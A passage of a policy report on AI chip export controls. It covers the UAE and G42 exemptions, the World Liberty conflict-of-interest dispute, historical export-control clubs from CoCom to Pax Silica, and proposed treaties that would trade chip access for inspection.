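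The UAE invests in the United States in return for chips. It has pledged $1.4 trillion, and a framework the two governments agreed in May 2025 also requires it to match its AI data centres at home with investment in American ones. The Emirati company Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Both projects are small compared with Stargate UAE, but the $1.4 trillion pledge also covers energy, factories and minerals.

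MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund also owns Anthropic shares, as do investment vehicles linked to the Abu Dhabi groups Mubadala and IHC. The size of their holdings is not public, but EnterpriseAM notes that no Gulf investor has the 5 per cent that Anthropic would have had to disclose in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. At the $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion valuation that existing investors expect, 5 per cent would be worth $75 billion to $88 billion, so a fund could own a very valuable stake and still be far from controlling the company.

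In late 2026, OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

### From single approvals to a standing status

Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Washington approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States in return. The approvals did not extend to G42, which could host American-owned chips but not yet buy the most advanced ones for itself.

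That changed on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, then Nvidia's most advanced product. According to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". People familiar with the agreements would not describe the specific conditions.

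The approval covered only a small part of what the UAE wanted. If a GB300 counts as one of the 72 chips in a standard 100-kilowatt Nvidia rack, then:

35,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 490 racks, or roughly 50 megawatts before cooling

That would fill about a quarter of Stargate's first 200 megawatts. Reuters had reported in May 2025 that negotiators had a preliminary agreement on up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, including 100,000 for G42. Delivery was also slow. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* cites Otaiba as saying the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026.

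Supporting the United States in the war with Iran helped the UAE get better terms for AI chips. According to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. UAE officials then asked the White House directly for a higher status under the export rules. They pointed to India, which had won better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a title the UAE has also held since 2024.

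The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) granted the request on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) removed the UAE from two groups of countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and moved it to group A:5, which includes many of Washington's closest partners. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the military partnership, the UAE's support in the war and its commitment to preventing diversion. It also said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

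Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and listed who would be exempt:

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment of AI chips | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | None |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | No licence | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | 6 April 2027 |
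| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS approves the company | Not applicable |

The eight companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list but, as the law firm Akin explains on Mondaq, the purchaser and any intermediary need not be. Other companies in the UAE can apply to join, and the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days.

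The UAE's improved status is therefore less secure than it looks. Its two leading AI companies are exempt for only 270 days, while their American competitors in the same country are exempt with no end date. BIS could also tighten the terms as quickly as it relaxed them.

The November 2026 rule left the arrangement in place. Holland & Knight report that exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE still need a licence, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Preapproval does not override BIS's end-use controls, so G42's suppliers would still need a licence if G42 rented a Chinese company more computing power than the new limit allows.

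### Would G42 have to become American?

The July rule gives G42 and Core42 two ways to keep their exemption after 6 April 2027. They can "become U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for renewed approval. BIS did not define the first option. Export-control lawyers quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a condition. Becoming a U.S. company might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares to American investors, or putting the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board.

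According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Emirati officials have indicated to Washington that G42 plans to become mostly owned by American investors. Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in September 2026. G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties and keeps reviewing its options. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure the company. She expects the ambiguity to last as long as Washington sees commercial benefit and no evidence of risk.

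American ownership would also damage one of G42's main products. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising them legal and political control over the work they run on its computers. American law can require an American company to hand over data stored anywhere, so G42 would secure its chip supply but lose much of the independence it wanted the chips for. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, said that becoming American "would fatally compromise" the sovereign AI offer.

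Washington may have had several reasons for the condition, all compatible with the rule's text. A deadline lets it withdraw access if chips leak to China, and it gives American negotiators something to trade when the exemption comes up for renewal. The administration has also taken a stake in Intel and a special share in US Steel, so it may want one in G42.

### Saudi Arabia's licence

Humain and G42 had equal standing in November 2025, but Humain has had no equivalent of the July rule. Park told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke Saudi Arabia's licence for a particular product or user, and that this access "may be ephemeral". The UAE's status is written into the export regulations and covers the whole country, so BIS would have to change the rule to withdraw it.

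Park attributes part of the difference to defence. Only the UAE and India are Major Defense Partners, while Saudi Arabia has the more common status of Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and Park isn't sure whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. Timing may also have contributed, though she puts little weight on it. The UAE signed its framework six months before Saudi Arabia signed its memorandum on AI.

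The UAE has spread its investment across data centres, research and AI companies, while Saudi Arabia is concentrating on data centres. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks compares the kingdom to a landlord because it provides the building and the power, while tenants bring the chips, models and customers. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Saudi cloud operators pay about 4.8 US cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, compared with about 9 cents for American industry. A Saudi research centre estimates that this lowers the lifetime cost of a data centre by 30 per cent.

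Marks doubts that this advantage will hold at scale. The current price reflects existing power stations, and the state is paying for much of the new capacity. Under high-growth assumptions, AI data centres could use up to 11.6 per cent of Saudi electricity by 2030. The government would then have to pay a large subsidy or pass the cost on to other users or to the tenants.

Finding tenants may be harder still. The leading American developers have committed most of their training work to other suppliers through 2027. Companies that only want to run finished models can move their work more easily and compare Gulf prices with those in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. Marks argues that a tenant's data and customer relationships make it expensive to leave, but this protects the landlord only after the tenant has moved in. Chinese developers would be natural customers because they are short of compute.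 Humain's promise not to build on Chinese technology does not stop it from renting to Chinese companies, but the November 2026 rule now limits how much American computing power it can rent to them without a licence.

### Dependence on one supplier

The most obvious objection to the strategy is that the UAE has exchanged one weakness for another. It can plan its power supply for decades, but its AI programme could still depend on a decision in Washington next April. Nvidia supplies nearly all the chips available under the July rule. AMD and Qualcomm could supply others, but their products need the same American approvals. Much of the software comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle.

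Soliman replies that the dependence is mutual. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, both investors in G42, have influence in Washington and would lose money if G42 could no longer buy chips. Emirati funds also help finance American AI companies whose shares matter greatly to the American stock market. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Soliman said he found a complete reversal hard to imagine, even if the Democrats won the House of Representatives.

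These are good reasons for Washington to renew the exemption, but Abu Dhabi cannot renew it itself. MGX's shares in Anthropic carry no right to Nvidia chips. If Washington refused new supplies, the data centres already running would soon be a generation behind. Openly available models would make the UAE less dependent on American software, as Soliman hopes, but it would still need chips to run them. The strategy gives Washington more to lose by cutting the UAE off, which may well be the most that a country without a chip industry can achieve.

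### China and the security of the chips

Washington's main worry has been that Gulf companies would let China use American technology. G42 ended its extensive dealings with Chinese companies in November 2023 and promised to give up its interests in Huawei, which cleared the way for Microsoft's investment. A spokesperson told Semafor that G42's security system was designed to exceed licence conditions and give verifiable assurance against diversion. Its Emirati data centres contain only Western hardware. Their computing systems are encrypted and physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, which an attacker might otherwise use to get in.

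G42's promises do not bind the rest of the Emirati state. Park notes that the sovereign funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China. Huawei has also run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, so links to China do not clearly explain why the UAE got better terms. BIS cites the UAE's export control system and its cooperation with the American officer stationed there. The detailed conditions of the 2025 licences are unpublished, so outsiders have little to rely on except assurances from G42 and the two governments.

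Michael Sobolik, of the conservative Hudson Institute, objects to the reasoning behind the July rule, arguing that the UAE's help against Iran does not show that it can keep a data centre secure. His point is hard to dismiss because BIS gave military cooperation as a reason for relaxing controls on technology that could leak through an ally as well as an enemy. Good relations make inspection and enforcement easier, but both are still necessary.

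### The World Liberty stake

The UAE's investments also include a share in a company partly owned by the American president. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, an Abu Dhabi vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*, $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. In a separate deal, MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

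House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) accuses Trump of accepting "digital kickbacks from foreign and criminal interests". In June 2026, Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee alleged that Emirati investments repeatedly preceded favourable American decisions, including some on chips, but their report did not establish that one was given in exchange for the other.

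The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives, and called the July decision one of the administration's most significant achievements. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) quotes a World Liberty spokesperson as saying that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the transaction and that claims of a link to chip policy were "100% false". Trump said in a November interview that he knew nothing about the company and that his sons ran it.

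Trump's administration was deciding whether G42 could have chips after his family's company, World Liberty, had taken money from an investor backed by G42's chairman. That was a conflict of interest even if the chips were not given in exchange for the investment. The timing alone does not prove such an exchange. The UAE had sought chips since the Biden administration, had pledged far larger sums to the American economy, and by July 2026 had fought alongside the United States. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, though the World Liberty investors were Emirati.

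The dispute will still be open when G42's exemption expires. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who calls the deal corruption, will probably chair the Banking Committee from January 2027, with greater powers to investigate. A shareholder of the financial company Circle has sued Trump and World Liberty under the constitutional ban on certain payments from foreign states, and no court has yet decided whether the ban applies. *Democrats push to block World Liberty Financial bank charter after crypto turmoil* (The Block, 4 December 2026) reported that four House Democrats had asked regulators to pause or deny World Liberty's application for a bank charter and to explain how they would address national security concerns. The Commerce Department can still renew G42's approval, but any official who signs the renewal can now expect to explain it to Congress.

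## Clubs of allies: from CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement to Pax Silica

The UAE accepts Washington's conditions because no other country can sell it comparable chips in quantity. For many other goods, a buyer can turn to a second supplier, so a state that restricts exports loses the sale without stopping the purchase. Supporters of clubs (groups of states that coordinate policy and admit members by invitation) conclude that controls last only if the other supplier states share them. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* attributes this view to the US Congress, which expects coordination to close off other sources and keep American exporters from losing business to foreign rivals.

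The argument applies more to the machines that make AI chips than to the chips themselves. American companies design most AI chips, and US law still applies to those chips abroad. But Dutch and Japanese companies also sell chipmaking machines, and a Chinese factory that can't buy an American machine may be able to buy a Japanese one.

### CoCom: a veto over one another's exports

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and later from China. By 1953 it included the United States, Japan, West Germany and nearly all of NATO. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the policy to NATO's decision to rely on better technology as a "force multiplier", which meant controlling civilian goods with military uses as well as weapons.

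CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Members kept three lists, for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which banned some items, limited the quantity of others and allowed the rest if the seller monitored how the buyer used them. The number of banned items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had fallen to 149 by 1976.

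A company that wanted to sell a banned item needed an exception. Its government submitted the request to CoCom, where delegates met every week and a single objection could block the sale. In 1977 CoCom handled 1,087 requests. It approved 836 and refused 31, and the rest were withdrawn or still pending at the end of the year. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that were refused. American companies had filed 419 of the requests, many of them for computers, and none of the 419 was recorded as refused.

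The low refusal rate is a poor measure of how much trade CoCom prevented. Governments often kept difficult cases away from the committee and settled them privately at a high level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. Other sales were presumably so unlikely to be approved that nobody proposed them.

US aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but the members stayed. They could override a CoCom refusal by invoking their national interest, but an American official estimated that they had done so only about 12 times in 30 years. West German and French officials complained about CoCom but told the Office of Technology Assessment that it was useful. Japan could also cite its list to turn down a Chinese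 request without giving offence.

The complaints were mostly about the United States. It took the longest to review other members' requests, and French officials suspected that countries blocked a rival's sale until their own companies could offer the same product. The United States also required foreign companies to get a licence to re-export American goods. No other member did this, and the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the others took it as a sign of distrust. Besides its vote in the club, the United States therefore also had unilateral control over any product that contained its technology.

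### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

CoCom relied on each government to police its own companies. In the early 1980s a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB bought four computer-controlled milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* explains that the machines could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls.

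No CoCom member could legally sell the machines to the Soviet Union, so the two companies concealed what the machines were. A lawyer who led a later investigation told The Christian Science Monitor that the sale had been approved "at the highest level of Toshiba Machine Corporation". Japan's licensing system made the concealment easy. According to the National Academies, officials trusted companies to describe their exports truthfully, and this practice had worked without major controversy for over three decades.

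After the case became public in 1987, Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported. Much of the equipment went to military plants. CoCom's members could veto only the sales reported to it in Paris, and these unreported sales came from firms in several of its most important member countries.

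Washington pressed Japan and Norway to tighten their controls. A US government paper in the CIA's archive argued against mandatory trade sanctions in such cases, on the grounds that flexibility would bring more progress in the long run. Flexibility is a sensible way to treat an ally, but it also made enforcement depend on how much pressure Washington was willing to apply.

### Wassenaar: a common list and national discretion

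CoCom lost its main target when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Members removed 30 items from the industrial list in June 1990 and dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took effect in September 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that the founders wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market.

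Wassenaar covers conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. Its members agree on a list of items to control, but each decides for itself which exports to license. *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, by the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, describes members' two remaining obligations. They must report twice a year on the licences they have granted and refused, and they must consult any member that has refused to sell a sensitive item to a particular buyer before approving the same sale themselves.

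Suppose Washington refuses to license a machine for a factory in Shenzhen, and the factory orders the same machine from a Dutch company. The American delegate could have blocked the Dutch sale under CoCom, but Wassenaar only requires the Dutch government to talk to the Americans before approving it. Wassenaar's members also had no agreed policy on China. Their only understanding about which countries to worry about was verbal, and it named Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya.

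Wassenaar's main achievement is its common list, which by the end of 2023 gave exporters in 42 countries, by SIPRI's count, roughly the same definitions of what needs a licence. Roger Majak, a senior US export control official in the late 1990s, considered the list a success but called its implementation "very uneven and in many respects unsatisfactory".

Updating the Wassenaar list requires consensus, so Russia can veto new controls even though most other members now want to restrict exports to it. CoCom's veto had instead let the strictest member stop a sale. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russia has been blocking new items and that several major proposals have failed since 2022. The other members can't easily expel Russia because, as WorldECR (2024) notes, it would not vote for its own expulsion. They still make small updates and use the meetings to discuss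 chips and quantum computers.

Many members have responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on certain new technologies. CFISS counts eleven countries that had introduced or announced such controls (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and discusses the idea of a "Wassenaar minus one". A year later the European Commission added chipmaking equipment, advanced computing circuits and quantum technology to the EU's list, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports.

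*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Wassenaar as one model for a system that could halt dangerous AI training worldwide. Wassenaar is a poor model for that purpose because any member may license whatever exports it likes.

### How Japan and the Netherlands aligned their controls

The most important shared controls on AI hardware arose outside both institutions. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced matching rules only in 2023, although the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the US controls as coordinated with them. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. In September the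 Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. It had kept the extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019.

Both governments acted under their own laws, and neither rule named China. They had their own security reasons, but they also knew that US law can apply to foreign machines built with American technology. The three supplier countries coordinated through negotiation, without a common vote or any duty to approve or refuse the same orders.

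The arrangement has held, but the three governments still disagree about how far it should go. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the newest US-led club, in June 2026 despite what Sterling (2026) describes in *Netherlands to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite ASML dispute* as disputes over ASML's exports to China.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a club of allies, on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* cites his argument that the G7 and G20 are unsuited to managing the AI economy.

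Seven countries signed Pax Silica at the start: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE followed in January, and India became the tenth signatory on 20 February 2026. At a summit in Washington in June, the EU signed as a bloc, and the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Argentina and Kazakhstan were among the countries that joined. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. The AI Opportunity Statement, another 2026 text, commits countries to favour growth over strict regulation of AI and had 35 signatories.

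The Atlantic Council thinks Washington chose members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips and equipment, Australia has minerals, and the Gulf states have energy and capital. Taiwan has not signed, but it has endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

The founding declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is two pages of shared intentions. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on technology, "seek" to build trusted networks and data centres, and will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to advanced technology. On export controls, they say only that they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies". The declaration does not list controlled goods, set out a procedure for settling disputes or promise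 chips.

Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* describes a Commission statement, made before the EU signed, that the Pax Silica declaration is "not legally binding" and leaves European export controls and investment screening untouched. The Commission also wanted Washington to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. France had held up the Commission's mandate to join in March, and The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) gives commercial reasons for joining, including investment, high-tech jobs and the country's leading position in the chip industry.

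Alongside the declaration, Washington has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and minerals, and signatories get help buying American AI products. Helberg has also announced a "Pax Pass", which would speed trusted partners' AI supplies through Panama.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the ten earliest signatories adopted a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It identifies "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" as things they should protect together. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" who obtained them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy and computer systems on which AI supply chains depend. The text uses the American term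 "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that some participants mean artificial intelligence by it.

The declaration's definitions are broad enough to cover AI chips, lithography machines and data centres, but it names none of them. Each government still has to decide what counts as sensitive and who is hostile. The full text, as reprinted by Tulsa Today, ends by affirming that protecting these things is "a shared endeavor".

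The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs"
- AI security and resilience

*Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, adds that delegates discussed what the groups could deliver in six months. The supply-chain and security groups could in principle draw up a common control list, but the declaration does not require them to.

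The EU and the Netherlands did not sign. They may not have refused, since the meeting was a "Founders Retreat" and all ten signatories had joined by February. But the declaration on protecting AI technology lacks the signatures of the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC.

### Multilateral, or a US policy with signatories?

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end | 42 in 2023 | 25 in August 2026 |
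| Common list of controlled goods | Yes | Yes | No |
| One member can block another's export | Yes | No | No |
| Members must report refused licences | Requests went to all members | Yes | No |
| Russia | Target | Member | Outside |
| China | Target | Outside | Outside |

CoCom had no treaty, but it was multilateral because its decisions guided every member and the United States needed the other members' consent to grant exceptions to its own companies. Pax Silica places no comparable constraint on the United States.

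Pax Silica does little to constrain the United States, which leads it, and membership evidently doesn't decide who gets chips. The BIS rule on remote access, released within a day of the San Francisco signing, tightened the terms for Singapore and for Israeli chip designers, though both countries had helped found the group and had just signed the new declaration. The UAE had obtained its better terms separately.

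Access to AI models follows the same pattern. The National reported that in June 2026, the month of the Washington summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models. A State Department representative said that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance and that the coalition was built on that understanding. The cutoff is hard to reconcile with the coalition's founding promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

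Pax Silica does benefit its members. India, Singapore and the UAE, which had resented their place in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule, now belong to the same group as Japan and the United Kingdom. The loose form also helps explain why so many countries joined so quickly. West German officials warned in 1979 that CoCom would probably collapse if its members tried to make it a formal organisation, and France would hardly have accepted a binding Pax Silica.

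For now, Pax Silica is a US policy that other countries have signed. It coordinates investment and may make later agreements easier, but each supplier can still sell what its own law allows. The proposed Secure Chips Agreement, which would grant access to chips in return for inspection, would create the mutual obligations that Pax Silica lacks. Smaller steps would also create them, such as a common control list from the working groups or a licence exemption for members that apply it.

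### China's objection to closed groups

China objected the day after the San Francisco signing. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed ideological dividing lines and "exclusive groupings", according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. She said all parties should develop and govern AI together.

At the launch, VOA reports, the State Department presented Pax Silica as a way to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to apply pressure, and denied that it was meant to isolate any country. Other members also describe it in terms of their own resilience. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, speaks of "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technological independence through alliances.

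The denial that the group is aimed at China is not very convincing. Neither declaration names China, and a country may reasonably want more than one source of minerals or chips. But the texts criticise "non-market practices" and overcapacity, which are standard American complaints about China, and Asia Times considers the founding declaration clearly aimed at it. China is right that the group is closed to it, but its objection does not answer the security argument for keeping certain technology from a military rival. A group open to that rival could not do this, as Wassenaar's experience with Russia suggests.

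China has meanwhile started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its foreign minister signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) lists Kazakhstan among the 29 countries represented at the ceremony. Kazakhstan had joined the American club, Pax Silica, three weeks earlier, and this has not kept it out of the Chinese organisation.

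## Chips in exchange for inspection: treaty proposals modelled on nuclear control

Members of Pax Silica take on few duties and get no promise of chips in return. Several researchers have proposed a firmer exchange, in which states that open their data centres to inspectors may buy advanced chips and others may not. They borrow the idea from nuclear energy, where governments faced a similar difficulty because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

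### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American plan for controlling nuclear technology relied on international ownership. On 14 June 1946 the US delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage uranium mining and every plant capable of making bomb material. National governments would keep only safer work, such as research, under licence. Baruch built on an earlier American report, which had argued that inspectors could not reliably catch a state misusing a plant it was allowed to run. If no state were allowed to run such a plant, finding one in a state's hands would be enough to prove a violation.

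Baruch also wanted to remove the Security Council veto over punishing violators. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. The commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

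Governments eventually built a system that leaves nuclear plants under national control and sends inspectors to check them. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civilian nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help was not used for military purposes. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other parties renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. They also accepted IAEA safeguards, which are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections used to detect whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. The chip proposals copy Article III of the treaty, which allows parties to supply states without nuclear weapons with nuclear material,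 or the equipment to process it, only if safeguards apply.

Safeguards took time to develop. The first ones covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and the IAEA had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s, and the country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Despite these failures, Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the system the most successful one available for preventing catastrophic misuse of nuclear technology.

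### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that chips suit this kind of control even better than nuclear goods do. Each of the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while several steps in chip production depend on a single company. Belfield proposes four institutions, and at each level participants are rewarded with access to chips.

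The first is national regulation tied to compute. A developer planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have to notify its government. Over the years the duties would grow to include a risk assessment, perhaps official permission, protection against theft by foreign states, reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and independent safety tests before release. If a company refused to comply, the government could stop it from accumulating enough chips for such a run. When Belfield wrote, the United States had begun to require notification through an executive order, but according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it revoked the order in January 2025.

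An International AI Agency would then align these national rules and check that governments and companies followed them. Like the IAEA, it would also have to spread the benefits of the technology, for instance by helping members with skills and computing infrastructure. Its staff would start by comparing companies' published safety policies with their conduct. Much later, they might enter the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen racks without seeing trade secrets.

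The penalty for non-compliance would come from the Secure Chips Agreement, whose parties would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. They would resume sales if the state later complied. To track the chips, they would first set up a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield expects exporting states to join because none of them would want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated, and importing states to join so that they can keep buying chips.

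The last proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train the largest models together. Belfield cites the F-35 fighter aircraft as a precedent, since allies share its cost and receive tiered access based on their contributions. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The United States would make the decisions after consulting the other members, who could object or leave. The project would buy the newest chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them, then resell them to licensed organisations when the next generation arrived. Private developers would have to join or use older hardware. Belfield ranks this project above a purely private or national one for legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, but last for feasibility.

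Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger at the export controls and American fears of espionage. This would differ greatly from the NPT, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated together. Belfield argues that, unlike the 2024 export controls, the Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips. That advantage has shrunk since January 2026, when the United States began to allow some H200 sales to China without asking to inspect how China regulates AI.

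### A ban governed by Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make China central to their proposed treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a far narrower idea than the US government's term Super Intelligence. They believe such a system could kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Their fifteen draft articles would therefore halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

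| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, using only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
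| Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. A cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has a TPP of roughly 253,000. The American rule of November 2026 lets a Chinese company rent 47 times as much abroad. Scher and colleagues chose the two sets of limits to work together. Running 8-bit calculations at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore train modest models, but breaking the ban would be impractical.

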